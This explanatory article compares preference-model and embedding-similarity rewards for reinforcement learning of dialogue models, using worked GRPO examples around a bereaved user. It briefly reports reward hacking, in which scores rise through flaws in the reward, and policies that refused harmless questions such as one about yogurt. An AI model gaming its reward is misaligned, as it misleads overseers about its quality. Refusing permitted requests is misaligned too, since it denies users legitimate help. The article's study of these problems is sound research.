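# Preference-model rewards and embedding-similarity rewards in reinforcement learning for dialogue models

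## How a reward shapes a dialogue model, and the two kinds of reward compared

A dialogue model is a language model built for conversation. It takes in what the user has written so far and produces a reply one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers usually start by training a network to predict the next token across a very large body of text. They then train it to reproduce the replies in example conversations, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model generates its own replies instead of copying examples. A scoring procedure gives each reply a number, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring replies more probable.

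In mathematics or programming, the reward can be a simple check that gives 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Open-ended dialogue has no such check. If someone writes that they have failed an exam, a good reply might be a joke, a practical suggestion or a plain "that's rotten", depending on who is writing and what they were hoping for. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) attribute the difficulty to coherence, fluency and informativeness being subjective qualities that discrete rules do not define well.

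Developers therefore need a substitute for the check, and two are common. One is a preference model, which is trained on human choices between replies. The other is embedding similarity, which measures how close a reply is to a reference reply written in advance by a person or a stronger model. The two can disagree sharply about the same reply, and dialogue models trained on them can end up talking quite differently. Much of the direct evidence on this difference dates from 2025 and 2026 and comes from models with a few billion parameters, so it may not apply to the largest systems.

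### One step of training

The model being trained is called the policy. For any prompt x, the policy assigns a probability to every possible reply y, and reinforcement learning changes those probabilities. In game-playing or robotics, an agent takes many actions and collects rewards along the way. The RLHF Book, an online textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback, describes the standard setup for language models, in which the whole reply counts as one action and receives one score.

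Much of the recent work uses an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. The policy generates a group of G replies to the same prompt. The reward procedure scores each of them. The algorithm then works out how far each reply stands above or below its group, a quantity called the advantage:

advantage of reply i = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

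Training makes the tokens of a reply more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative, with larger changes the further the advantage is from zero. A clipping rule limits how much one batch of replies can change the probabilities. The older standard method, PPO, needs a second network of roughly the policy's size to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, so it doesn't need that network. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 replies per question, while Li and colleagues used groups of four.

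Each reply has a single advantage, which applies to every token in it. If a reply opens with a kind sentence and then runs to twelve bullet points, training reinforces or discourages both together. Training also acts only on replies the policy generates. If none of the four replies is a short condolence, no reward can reinforce one at that step. If all four replies score the same, their advantages are zero and the prompt provides no training signal.

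A further term, the KL penalty, keeps the policy close to its starting point. It compares the probabilities that the policy and a frozen copy of the starting model assign to the same tokens, and penalises the policy for the difference. A coefficient, β, sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is meant to hold off over-optimisation, which is training after higher scores stop meaning better replies.

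In the older form of the method, an exact formula shows how closely the penalty keeps the best policy to the starting model. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) restates it. The best policy takes the starting model's probability for each reply, multiplies it by e raised to the power (reward / β), and rescales the results so that they sum to one. A reply that the starting model would almost never write stays rare unless its reward is large relative to β. GRPO's penalty has a different form, which leads to a different formula. Vojnovic and Yun's analysis suggests that with β at 0.04, which they give as the default in a popular training library, the reward may largely determine the final policy. *DeepSeekMath* used the same value. According to the RLHF Book, many developers of reasoning models now switch the penalty off. The penalty at common settings therefore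 doesn't guarantee that a flawed reward will do only slight damage.

### Two rewards, and some near relations

A preference reward model is a function with a single number as its output:

r(x, y)

where x is the prompt and y the reply. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its final internal state into a score. Its makers collect pairs of replies to one prompt, ask people which they like better, and adjust the model until the chosen reply tends to score higher (Bradley-Terry training). Only differences between scores enter that adjustment, so a score of 2.1 means nothing by itself. This suits GRPO rather well, and *DeepSeekMath* makes the point: a reward model built from comparisons feeds an algorithm that only ever compares replies within a group.

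An embedding-similarity reward needs an encoder f, a network that turns a text into a vector (its embedding) in such a way that texts with similar meanings tend to get vectors pointing in similar directions. Given a reference reply y*, the reward is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

r(y) = cos(f(y), f(y*))

The score equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and falls as they diverge. The formula does not include the user's message x, so the message affects the score only through the reference. If the reference misses the point of the message, the reward cannot correct for this.

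Supervised fine-tuning and the similarity reward both rely on the same reference reply. Fine-tuning raises the probability of that exact reply, while the similarity reward raises the probability of whichever of the policy's own replies came closest to it in meaning, even if the two share no words.

In practice people adjust the raw cosine. *Calibration-Reasoning Framework for Descriptive Speech Quality Assessment* (2026) adds one and divides by two to put it on a scale from 0 to 1. In *Shaping Explanations*, Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to explain Italian medical-school exam questions and found that cosines among explanations were generally high. They subtracted from each score the cosine between the generated explanation and an average vector for the dataset, then multiplied the result by four. The 0-to-1 mapping would make no difference to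 GRPO if the cosine were the only reward, because shifting or rescaling all the rewards in a group leaves the advantages unchanged (Vojnovic and Yun). Multiplying by four matters only because Pappone and colleagues added other rewards. Their subtraction matters more because it varies from one reply to the next and lowers the score of text that merely resembles the typical explanation.

Older measures of closeness, such as BLEU and ROUGE, count how many words or short word sequences a reply shares with its reference. One version of ROUGE, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both in the same order, allowing gaps. Suppose the reference is "I'm so sorry you lost him. What was he like?" The reply "How awful. Tell me about your dog." shares no words with it, while "I'm so sorry you lost him. What was he worth?" shares nine out of ten. The main reason for using an encoder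 is that it should handle the first reply better than a word count does, but it might still place the second reply close to the reference. BERTScore is between word counts and the encoder method. It uses embeddings, but it pairs individual tokens by the similarity of their vectors, whereas the cosine above compares a single vector for each whole text.

A developer can also use an LLM judge, a language model prompted to score or compare replies, to rate how well a reply agrees with its reference. The score depends on the judge's instructions, so the developer can tell it to ignore length or attend to tone, which isn't possible with cosine similarity. The judge also requires far more computation per reply. It can rate a reply without a reference, too, which makes it more like a preference reward model.

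Whether a reward uses a reference and whether it uses human judgements are separate design choices. Li and colleagues built a scorer, PrefBERT, that uses both. It takes in the reference and the new reply together and is trained to predict people's ratings on a five-point scale. Comparing the plain preference model with the plain cosine is useful because the preference model uses only human judgements and the cosine uses only a reference.

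### Four replies to a bereaved user

A user writes that their dog died this morning, and the policy generates four replies. The human-written reference briefly expresses sympathy and then asks about the dog, so it resembles reply C. The scores below are invented. The standard deviation divides by the number of replies (four), as in Vojnovic and Yun's definition.

| Reply | Preference score | Advantage | Cosine to reference | Advantage |
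|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a long list of advice | 2.1 | 1.39 | 0.42 | −0.55 |
| B: condolence with tips | 1.4 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| C: a short condolence with a question | 0.3 | −0.89 | 0.71 | 1.44 |
| D: an off-topic reply | 0.2 | −1.01 | 0.32 | −1.23 |

The preference scores average 1.0 with a standard deviation of about 0.79, so reply A gets (2.1 − 1.0) / 0.79, or 1.39. The cosines average 0.50 with a standard deviation of about 0.146, so reply C gets (0.71 − 0.50) / 0.146, or 1.44.

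Both rewards make the off-topic reply less probable and the mixed reply B somewhat more probable, but they have opposite effects on A and C. The preference scores shift the policy towards lists of advice and away from the short condolence, and the cosines do the reverse. Training on thousands of prompts with the same pattern would produce two models that converse in recognisably different ways. The example shows only how this could happen. The numbers in the table were chosen for illustration, so whether actual preference reward models score advice above sympathy has to be tested empirically.

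The raw preference scores span 1.9 points and the cosines span 0.39, but after division by the standard deviation, the cosine advantages cover a slightly wider range. The division removes the scale of the raw differences, however small they are. If the four cosines had been 0.492, 0.505, 0.521 and 0.482, a tenth of the original spread, the advantages would have been the same. Vojnovic and Yun show that in a group of only two replies, the better one always gets +1 and the worse one −1, whatever the gap between them.

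This is fine if small differences in reward reflect real differences between the replies. But if the policy generates four nearly identical condolences late in training, with cosines of 0.701, 0.703, 0.706 and 0.702, the third gets an advantage of 1.60. That is more than reply C earned above for being the only reply that resembled the reference. The update is just as strong, even though the difference in cosine may come only from how a comma changes the encoder's output.

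*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) models each reward as a true value plus noise. The division helps when the rewards are reliable and hurts when they are noisy and tightly clustered. In the paper's experiments with dense, noisy rewards, performance improved without the division. The argument applies to scores from preference reward models as well as to cosines. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a related bound, in which the minimum error in the update from a prompt grows as the variance of that prompt's rewards shrinks, other things equal.

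*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), which studies recommender systems rather than dialogue, describes an extreme case in which a hit on an item that one person out of 40 had named could receive the same advantage as a hit on an item that all 40 had named. One training run with this kind of reward diverged. Another, on a different model and with a control on length, trained without trouble, so the paper treats the extreme as a worst case. A variant called Dr. GRPO remedies this by only subtracting the group's mean, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains. In the dog example, it would give reply C a push of 0.21 under the cosines and reply A a push of 1.1 under the preference scores. Anyone comparing the two rewards would then need to ask whether a difference in results came from the rewards or from the size of the steps.

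### Measuring empathy

Neither reward measures empathy, so researchers who want to know how training affected a model's empathy need a separate empathy score. The available scores measure rather different things.

The most explicit scheme is EPITOME, which Sharma, Miner and colleagues introduced in *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (2020). It rates a reply from 0 (absent) to 2 (strong) on each of three mechanisms of empathy. The examples here are replies to a person who wrote that they were about to have an anxiety attack.

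- An *emotional reaction* expresses warmth, compassion or concern. "Everything will be fine" is weak, and "I feel really sad for you" is strong because it names the feeling.
- An *interpretation* communicates an understanding of what the person feels. "I understand how you feel" is weak. "This must be terrifying" is strong.
- An *exploration* asks about what the person has not said. "What happened?" is weak because it would fit any message, whereas "Are you feeling alone right now?" is strong.

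Replies that only give advice or facts score zero on all three. In the dog example, reply A had the highest preference score but would score zero here if it contained only advice, while C would earn points for its condolence and its question. This follows from how EPITOME defines its terms, and someone who thinks good practical help can itself be a way of understanding a person would not consider EPITOME neutral. The rule is, however, consistent with the older clinical scales that Sharma and colleagues worked from.

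Eight trained crowdworkers applied the scheme to 10,143 pairs of posts and responses from two online platforms. Agreement between them averaged 0.69 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, which is respectable for a subject this hard to pin down. A classifier fitted to these labels reached about 80% accuracy. This slightly overstates the classifier's performance, because 78% of the responses on one platform contained no interpretation, so a program that always answered "none" for that mechanism would have been right 78% of the time there. Macro-F1, which weights rare and common labels equally, was about 70%.

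EPITOME also concerns *expressed* empathy, meaning what is in the text. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the person receiving a reply may perceive it differently, and that asking people in distress for ratings raises ethical problems. Automatic scorers may also fail to take the recipient into account, since *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language* (2025) cites an earlier finding that models tend to ignore the speaker's context when they rate a response. Such a scorer would give "that must be terrifying" the same score whether the user had described a panic attack or a minor inconvenience.

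This matters more once the score becomes a reward. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Facilitating Empathic Conversations in Online Mental Health Support*, used the EPITOME classifier both to train a system that rewrites supportive messages and to evaluate it. They recognized that a system could turn every message into "That must have been really hard for you" and appear to have solved the task. So they added rewards for fluency, specificity to the context and diversity, and had experts in clinical psychology compare the results with those of other systems. The expert comparison deserves the most weight here, because training a system on a score is almost certain to raise that score.

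LLM judges are cheaper than clinicians, but their results depend heavily on which qualities the prompt lists. *DELTA* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested counselling replies on a dataset drawn from the television drama *In Treatment*. Its judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, rated comprehensiveness, professionalism, authenticity and safety, but not empathy, though the authenticity score presumably reflects some of it. GPT-4o with a plain prompt scored 73.5 out of 100 overall. The dataset's own counsellor lines apparently scored 39.7 overall and only 8.7 on comprehensiveness. Scoring comprehensiveness penalizes a therapist who says a few words and waits, so it would be a mistake to treat such a gap as a finding about empathy. Human ratings avoid this problem, but human raters, like LLM judges, are usually onlookers rather than the person seeking support.

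### Emotion matching, and the question of what to match

An emotion-matching score measures only how well the emotion in a reply matches some target. The usual tool is an emotion classifier, which gives a text a probability for each of several emotions.

Yang and colleagues turned such a score into a GRPO reward. Their classifiers estimate the client's emotions from video, voice and text, and the reply's emotions from its text, over eight shared categories. The reward is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance (a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are) between the client's and the reply's emotion probabilities, averaged across the three channels. They aim for a reply that is emotionally compatible with the client "without rigid mirroring", but it is not clear that the formula achieves this. The distance is zero only when the distributions are identical, so on any single channel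 an exact mirror gets the highest reward. The effect is weaker across all three channels, because the client's face, voice and words seldom agree and a reply cannot mirror all of them at once.

The same calculation can use the emotion of the reference reply as its target, and a reply that matches the user's emotion well can match the reference's poorly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the emotions are sadness, caring and curiosity. The bereaved user's message is 90% sadness and 10% caring. The reference, which contains a condolence and a question, is 20% sadness, 50% caring and 30% curiosity. A reply that only expresses shared grief, at 80% sadness and 20% caring, has a match of 0.88 to the user and 0.42 to the reference, using base-2 logarithms. A reply with the same emotional profile as the reference has a match of 1.0 to the reference but only 0.35 to the user.

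## The case for rewards learned from human preferences

Emotion matching requires someone to decide in advance whether a reply should share the user's sadness or respond to it differently. A preference reward model avoids that choice because the people who compare replies don't have to justify their answers or turn them into a rule. Few people could say how long a condolence should be or when a question becomes intrusive, but many would see immediately that one reply to the bereaved dog owner is kinder than another. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the switch from numerical labels to comparisons as the central step of the approach.

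A preference-model reward has two more advantages. Since r(x, y) needs only a message and a reply, a developer can score any reply to any message, even if the message has no reference reply. The score also has no built-in ceiling. Cosine similarity is highest at the reference, so a reply that improves on the reference cannot score higher than a copy of it. Supervised fine-tuning has a similar limit, because the model also learns to copy the mediocre examples. A preference model that ranks fair replies above poor ones and good replies above fair ones might extend the pattern and give its highest score to a reply better than any in its training data. This possibility is the most attractive part of the case but also the least secure, because nobody has compared replies of that kind.

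### From choices to a score

Call the reply that an annotator chose y⁺ and the other one y⁻. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, converts the two scores into the probability of that choice:

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = sigmoid(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

In the earlier example, reply A (the list of advice) scored 2.1 and reply C (the short condolence) scored 0.3. The difference is 1.8, so the predicted probability that a person would choose A over C is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.8)), or about 0.86. Equal scores would give a probability of 0.5.

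Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over all pairs:

loss = −log P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = log(1 + e^(r(x, y⁻) − r(x, y⁺)))

If the annotator chose A, the loss is 0.15 and the scores hardly change. If the annotator chose C, the loss is 1.95, and training raises C's score and lowers A's. The strength of the correction equals the probability the model assigned to the response the annotator rejected, which is 0.14 in the first case and 0.86 in the second. After many such corrections, the developers freeze the reward model and use r as the reward in GRPO or PPO.

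Adding 5 to every score for this prompt would give A 7.1 and C 5.3. The difference would still be 1.8, so neither the probability nor the loss would change. The human choices therefore don't determine this constant, and it can vary from prompt to prompt, so a condolence and a piece of code that both score 2.1 may not be equally good. This doesn't harm training, since such shifts don't affect GRPO and the constant cancels out of the older formula for the best policy. But the score doesn't show whether a reply is good enough. If all four replies to the dog owner are callous, the least callous one still gets a positive advantage.

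The size of the gap between two Bradley-Terry scores is also easy to misread, because it reflects how many people prefer each response but not how strongly they prefer it. If 60 out of 100 people choose A over C, the best-fitting gap is log(60/40), or 0.41, even if the 60 barely noticed a difference and the 40 found A hurtful.

### What the preference data contain

Reward models described as learning from human preferences can be trained mostly on data that people haven't fully verified. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and trained a family of reward models on a curated 26 million. Over 99% of the pairs contain prompts or replies that language models wrote. Fewer than 20 trained annotators worked on them, and fewer than 500,000 pairs, under 2% of the curated set, went through full human verification.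 LLM judges and earlier reward models handled the rest.

Supportive conversation makes up little of this material. The three largest categories are information seeking (40.4% of prompts), coding (32.7%) and advice seeking (10.9%). Role play accounts for 0.37%. There is no category for emotional support, although some of it presumably falls under advice. The team classed about three quarters of the pairs as having an objective answer. Annotators followed written guidelines for each pair instead of simply reporting their own taste, and they gave priority to objective, uncontroversial pairs. These are sensible ways to get clean labels, but they make messages like the one about the dog less common in the data.

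Collections devoted to emotional support exist, and they are thousands of times smaller. They also differ in whose preference they record.

- *LLUMI* (2026) takes its labels from Reddit votes. Within a discussion thread, a comment in the top 2% by score counts as preferred to one in the bottom 15%, provided that at least 15 points separate them. With some added pairs that set human comments against a model's replies, this gives 4,390 pairs.
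- *ESCRAG-R1* (2026) has 3,667 pairs of counselling replies, all written by GPT-4o. The selection considers how supported the client would feel, whether the reply makes therapeutic sense, and whether it addresses the core problem.
- *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses 2,800 pairs drawn from conversations between people and dialogue models. Three annotators judged each pair and the majority decided. The preferred replies averaged 76 words and the rejected ones 70, so these annotators were apparently not just picking the longer text.

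Reddit voters are onlookers, and a witty comment can get more votes from them than a kind one. A reward model trained on their votes would learn what that community upvotes, which may not help the person who posted.

A preference model trained on a few thousand pairs may be more accurate if it is first trained on larger public datasets. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, trained preference models on large public sets of rankings from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia edits, and then on a small target dataset. With 500 or 5,000 target pairs, the extra stage clearly improved the accuracy of their larger models. The supportive datasets are about this size, but the study's target tasks were summaries, sentence completion and ethics questions, so expecting the same benefit for counselling replies is an extrapolation.

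### Evidence that preference models capture quality

The same 2021 work contains the classic argument for preferring comparisons to imitation. Askell and colleagues trained models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters in two ways on the same pairs of texts. One version learned to imitate the better text in each pair, and the other learned to score the better text above the worse one. The researchers then tested how well each version picked out the better text in new examples. To score texts with the imitation version, they used the average probability it assigned to the tokens.

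Preference modelling did much better than imitation learning on tasks where quality came in degrees, such as summaries that people had ranked, and its lead tended to grow with model size. There was little difference on tasks where an answer was simply right or wrong, such as code that passes or fails its tests. Askell and colleagues find this intuitive, because an imitation model must either train on only the few best examples or also copy worse ones, whereas a preference model can learn from bad examples what to score low. Replies to a grieving person also vary in quality by degrees, so the argument should carry over to dialogue. But the experiment tested only the ranking of existing texts. It did not train policies against the scores, and none of its ranked tasks was a conversation.

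*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) is the strongest evidence of how good a reward model trained on preferences can get. It keeps the plain Bradley-Terry loss and focuses on improving the data. In each of eight rounds, people verified a small set of preference pairs, LLM judges labelled a larger set using similar human-verified pairs as examples, and the team trained a reward model on the LLM labels. The team then identified the verified pairs this model got wrong and retrieved similar pairs for labelling. A second, automatic stage kept pairs from the remaining millions if the original label agreed with a reward model trained only on human-verified data and with at least one other check.

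The resulting 8-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which has 70 billion parameters. On a benchmark of 16,000 real human choices between chatbot answers, it scored 77.3 and the earlier model scored 64.2. Perhaps the most relevant test for dialogue is one in which the worse answer has the more impressive style. The earlier model picked the better answer in 54.0% of those cases, and the new one in 86.5%. Critics often complain that preference rewards favour polish and length. This improvement suggests that better data can reduce that problem considerably, at least where the reasons one answer is better can be checked.

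The experiments on curation fit less well with the idea that people know a good reply when they see one. Liu and colleagues started from a reward model with an average benchmark score of 71.0. Adding labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two replies raised this by 0.4 points, while labels from annotators who also had guidelines, search engines and LLM assistants raised it by 3.2. But many of the benchmark questions concern facts, mathematics and code, where a search engine is especially useful. It would not help much in deciding which of two condolences is warmer, so the result is weaker evidence about emotional support than its size suggests. In a separate comparison, filtering by LLM judges without human examples added only 0.1 points, while human filtering added 2.3, so the small human share of the data seems to matter a great deal.

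None of this shows that a learned score can track empathy. The best direct evidence for that comes from *From Measurement to Expertise* (Shayegani, Suh and colleagues, 2025), which used 672 conversations between people and AI assistants on matters ranging from writing help to distressing events. The users themselves, rather than the usual onlookers, rated the empathy they had experienced. The team froze an existing preference reward model and trained a small network on its internal representation to predict the users' ratings. The predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.43.

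The correlation of 0.43 is a real but modest signal, accounting for about 18% of the variation in ratings. Because this scorer predicts ratings instead of choices, its scores have a fixed scale, so in principle it could score every reply to a message low if they were all cold. The users wanted much more empathy when discussing distressing situations than when learning a skill, which supports learning the reward from people instead of writing one rule for all conversations.

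Shayegani and colleagues also trained add-on modules, called empathetic expert adapters, for different kinds of conversation. In distressing and personal conversations, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.27 on a specialised version of their reward model, 0.66 with written instructions about empathy, and 0.87 with the adapter. The team trained the adapters with supervised fine-tuning and used the reward models only to measure the results, so these scores don't show that reinforcement learning from an empathy reward works. The measurement is also partly circular, because GPT-4o produced empathetic versions of conversations according to the team's guidelines, and the team trained the adapters to imitate such versions and the specialised reward models to score them highly. The team leaves training a policy against these rewards to future work.

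### When people want different replies

The loss function treats disagreement between annotators as uncertainty about which reply is better. In emotional support, the disagreement may instead reflect real differences in what people want, since some want advice and others want someone to listen. Even specialists differ. In *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (2025), which built a preference dataset for counselling, two therapists agreed on 174 of 200 samples. In the Skywork project, people who relabelled subjective pairs without LLM tools matched the original human labels 76% of the time.

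A policy can end up nearly always writing the reply that only a narrow majority prefers. Suppose the starting model writes A and C equally often, and a 60-to-40 vote for A produces a gap of 0.41. Under the older formula, the best policy multiplies the odds of A over C by e^(0.41/β). With β at 1, it would preserve the 60-to-40 split. At 0.1 it would write A about 58 times as often as C, and at 0.04 about 25,000 times as often, so the 40 people who wanted the short condolence would hardly ever get one. These figures don't transfer exactly to GRPO, but GRPO also discards the narrowness of the vote when it divides by the standard deviation.

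In *Aligning Language Models with Human Preferences via a Bayesian Approach*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt at this problem. They used about 17,000 supportive replies, each labelled by two to four experts, and reduced the labels to acceptable or unacceptable. One preference model learned the majority label, and another learned the proportion of experts who accepted the reply. A third, called d-PM, treated the few expert labels as a first estimate of how people in general would divide, and corrected that estimate using patterns across the dataset. They then had a support model generate ten candidate replies per context and used contrastive training, a simpler relative of reinforcement learning, to make the higher-scoring candidates more probable.

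Annotators who imagined themselves as the person seeking help rated 100 replies on a five-point scale. Training on majority labels left the overall quality score unchanged at 2.598, while training on label proportions lowered it to 2.568 and d-PM raised it to 2.637. When asked how many people a reply would help, the annotators gave the original model 2.693, the majority version 2.763 and d-PM 2.783. These results favour modelling disagreement, but a gain of 0.04 points in overall quality is too small to be strong evidence. The goal is also open to question, because Wang and colleagues aimed for widely acceptable replies, and such a reply might not be anyone's first choice.

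A better defence of preference rewards is that r depends on the message as well as the reply. If the dog owner writes "I don't know what to do with his things", the preferred reply may well include practical advice, and a good reward model can reflect this. Averaging does harm when the conversation gives no clue to what the person wants, and even then, most people might prefer a reply that asks. This defence needs data in which annotators judged such cases consistently. Discouragingly, when Liu and colleagues mixed pairs with opposite preferences in early experiments, the reward models tended to pick up superficial cues such as text format. They describe the finding as under-studied. If it holds, conflicting labels about advice and comfort would not cancel out, and the reward might favour bullet points even though no annotator had them in mind.

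### From held-out pairs to a trained policy

Most of the numbers above measure accuracy on held-out pairs, meaning comparisons that the reward model did not see in training. Critics object that this accuracy is weak evidence of what happens once a policy trains against the score. Reinforcement learning generates new replies rather than using ones already collected, and it reinforces whichever score highest, including those that score highly by mistake. A reward model could therefore judge nine in ten ordinary pairs correctly and still misjudge the replies that the policy learns to produce.

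*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) reports that policies trained with a heavy weight on a harmlessness reward refused harmless questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training gave these refusals high scores, but a second reward model, kept out of training, penalised them.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. A reward model can rank every pair correctly while giving all the replies nearly the same score. Some algorithms then have very little signal to learn from, while GRPO magnifies the tiny differences. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) therefore treats the spread of scores as a separate property, and measures accuracy on the policy's own replies separately from accuracy on replies in an existing dataset.

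*RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduced one of the seven benchmarks in the Skywork comparison, tested whether reward models with higher benchmark scores produce better policies by training 8-billion-parameter policies with PPO. Reward models with low scores produced poor policies, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of similar quality. Policy quality dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different base model than the policy or had been trained on a different mix of prompts.

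Defenders can reply that better reward models do produce better policies, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* offers some evidence. It reports training two policies against each of four reward models and averaging the results over four tests of general instruction following.

| Reward model | Average on seven reward benchmarks | Llama-3.1-8B policy | Qwen2.5-7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | – | 33.2 | 40.0 |
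| Older Skywork, Llama 8B | 69.1 | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| Older Skywork, Gemma 27B | 71.2 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 4B | 77.8 | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | 85.8 | 40.9 | 52.3 |

The policies rank in the same order as their reward models in both columns, a closer match than one would expect from the objection. But the weakest reward model, with a respectable score of 69.1, left the Llama policy worse than before reinforcement learning. The two middle reward models are nearly tied on RewardBench 2 alone, at 75.3 and 75.5, but their Llama policies differ by almost four points. An average over several benchmarks therefore seems a better guide than any single one. None of the four tests targets emotional support, so a developer of a supportive dialogue model would still have to train a policy and look at its replies.

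The other defence is to adjust the scores. Lochab and Zhang (2025), in *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment*, found that a very small reward model of 44 million parameters misranked about a quarter of its own training pairs. They discarded those pairs and trained an add-on that estimates which scores are plausible for a given reply, then used it to adjust the original score. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against the adjusted scores and tracked its quality with a much larger reward model as a stand-in for human judgement. Reward hacking, in which the score rises through a flaw in the reward, still occurred, but later than with the unadjusted scores. The adjustment improved accuracy on the safety and reasoning portions of a standard benchmark but lowered it on the chat portion from 81.0% to 78.2%, which is a drawback for dialogue models. Lochab and Zhang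 suggest that acceptable chat replies are too subjective and too alike in style for the add-on to separate.

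## The case for rewards based on similarity to a reference reply

A developer who doubts that a model can reliably score subjective replies can instead obtain one good reply to each message and reward the policy for producing something similar. This is simpler than collecting preferences or explaining what makes a condolence good, because the reference reply is already an example of one.

The best argument for this reward is that a policy that maximized it would probably write something close to what a competent person wrote, because under a cosine reward the reference itself gets the maximum score of 1. With a preference reward model, nobody can say in advance which text would score highest, and it may be one that no person would write. A cosine reward could still give an odd text a high score if its vector happened to be almost the same as the reference's.

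The reward is also easier to inspect and repair. If the policy starts producing intrusive questions, a developer can find the intrusive reference replies and rewrite them. Correcting the same fault in a preference reward model usually means collecting new comparisons and training it again. The encoder is harder to inspect than the references because it is a neural network, and it is often unclear why a reply scored 0.71 and not 0.61.

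Similarity rewards can also be faster to compute than preference-model rewards. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that an 8-billion-parameter reward model took about 39 milliseconds to score one example, while a fast implementation of the word-overlap measure BLEU took 0.8 milliseconds. Cosine similarity requires an encoder, but a small one may be enough. Pappone and colleagues used one with 600 million parameters. References can also be cheap. Chang and colleagues paid $237 for 50,000 replies from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about half a cent each. Replies from trained counsellors would cost far more, and Chang and colleagues acknowledge that good references for complex open-ended tasks can cost more than preference judgments.

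Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can use the same references with less work than reinforcement learning, so the similarity reward also needs an advantage over SFT. Its main advantage is that the policy can keep its own wording as long as the meaning is close to the reference's. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* that training a model to copy exact wording from small, narrow datasets changes it more than the task requires and damages abilities it already had.

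### From a reference reply to a reward

Sentence encoders commonly learn from pairs of texts that mean the same thing, such as a sentence and its translation. Training moves the vectors of each pair closer together and those of unrelated texts further apart. Zhang and colleagues adapted an encoder this way on Tibetan and Chinese sentences, then tested it on a small set of sentence pairs that ranged from equivalent to unrelated. The cosine similarity between the vectors tracked the degree of equivalence. A developer of a supportive dialogue model would need a different test, such as whether the encoder separates a warm reply from a cold one with the same facts.

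During reinforcement learning, Zhang and colleagues scale every vector to length 1, so the cosine of two vectors is their dot product. The reference reply's vector never changes, so the developer can compute it once and store it.

Many developers then reshape the cosine. Zhang and colleagues use a threshold, τ (tau), and stretch the remaining range to run from 0 to 1:

R = 0 if s ≤ τ

R = (s − τ) / (1 − τ) if s > τ

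where s is the cosine. They set τ at the minimal adequacy that the model had reached after a short round of fine-tuning, so that training would refine decent outputs and ignore differences between poor ones. With τ at 0.5, a value chosen here for illustration, the short condolence from the earlier example, with its cosine of 0.71, gets a reward of 0.21 / 0.5, or 0.42.

Plashchinsky (2025), in *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)*, raises the cosine to a power instead, after replacing any negative value with zero:

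R = max(0, s)^α

He set the exponent α to 4 in every run. The short condolence has a cosine similarity of 0.71 and the advice list has 0.42, a ratio of 1.7. Raising both to the fourth power increases the ratio to about 8.

Applying both rules to the four replies to the bereaved dog owner, and then computing GRPO advantages, gives the following.

| Reply | Cosine | Advantage | Threshold reward (τ = 0.5) | Advantage | Fourth power | Advantage |
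|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a long list of advice | 0.42 | −0.55 | 0 | −0.75 | 0.031 | −0.69 |
| B: condolence with tips | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.10 | −0.17 | 0.092 | −0.06 |
| C: a short condolence with a question | 0.71 | 1.44 | 0.42 | 1.68 | 0.254 | 1.65 |
| D: an off-topic reply | 0.32 | −1.23 | 0 | −0.75 | 0.010 | −0.90 |

Training with the plain cosine makes reply B more probable, but either shaped reward makes it slightly less probable because C now accounts for most of the group's total reward. The threshold also gives the advice list and the off-topic reply the same reward, and if all four replies fell below it, the policy would learn nothing from the prompt. If all four were above it, the threshold would not affect GRPO with the cosine as the only reward, since shifting and rescaling the rewards leave the advantages unchanged. Plashchinsky trained with PPO, where the absolute size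 of the reward matters more.

Shaping can't correct for differences the encoder doesn't capture. Zhang and colleagues' encoder handles several languages, so an output that mixes Tibetan and Chinese can score well. They therefore added a second reward, 1 if the output stays in the right language and 0 otherwise, with a weight of 1.0 against 1.5 for similarity. When they removed the language reward from a version that combined cosine and BLEU, the average similarity to the references fell from 0.62 to 0.23. A simple program can detect this fault by checking which script a text uses, but no comparable program exists for detecting condescension.

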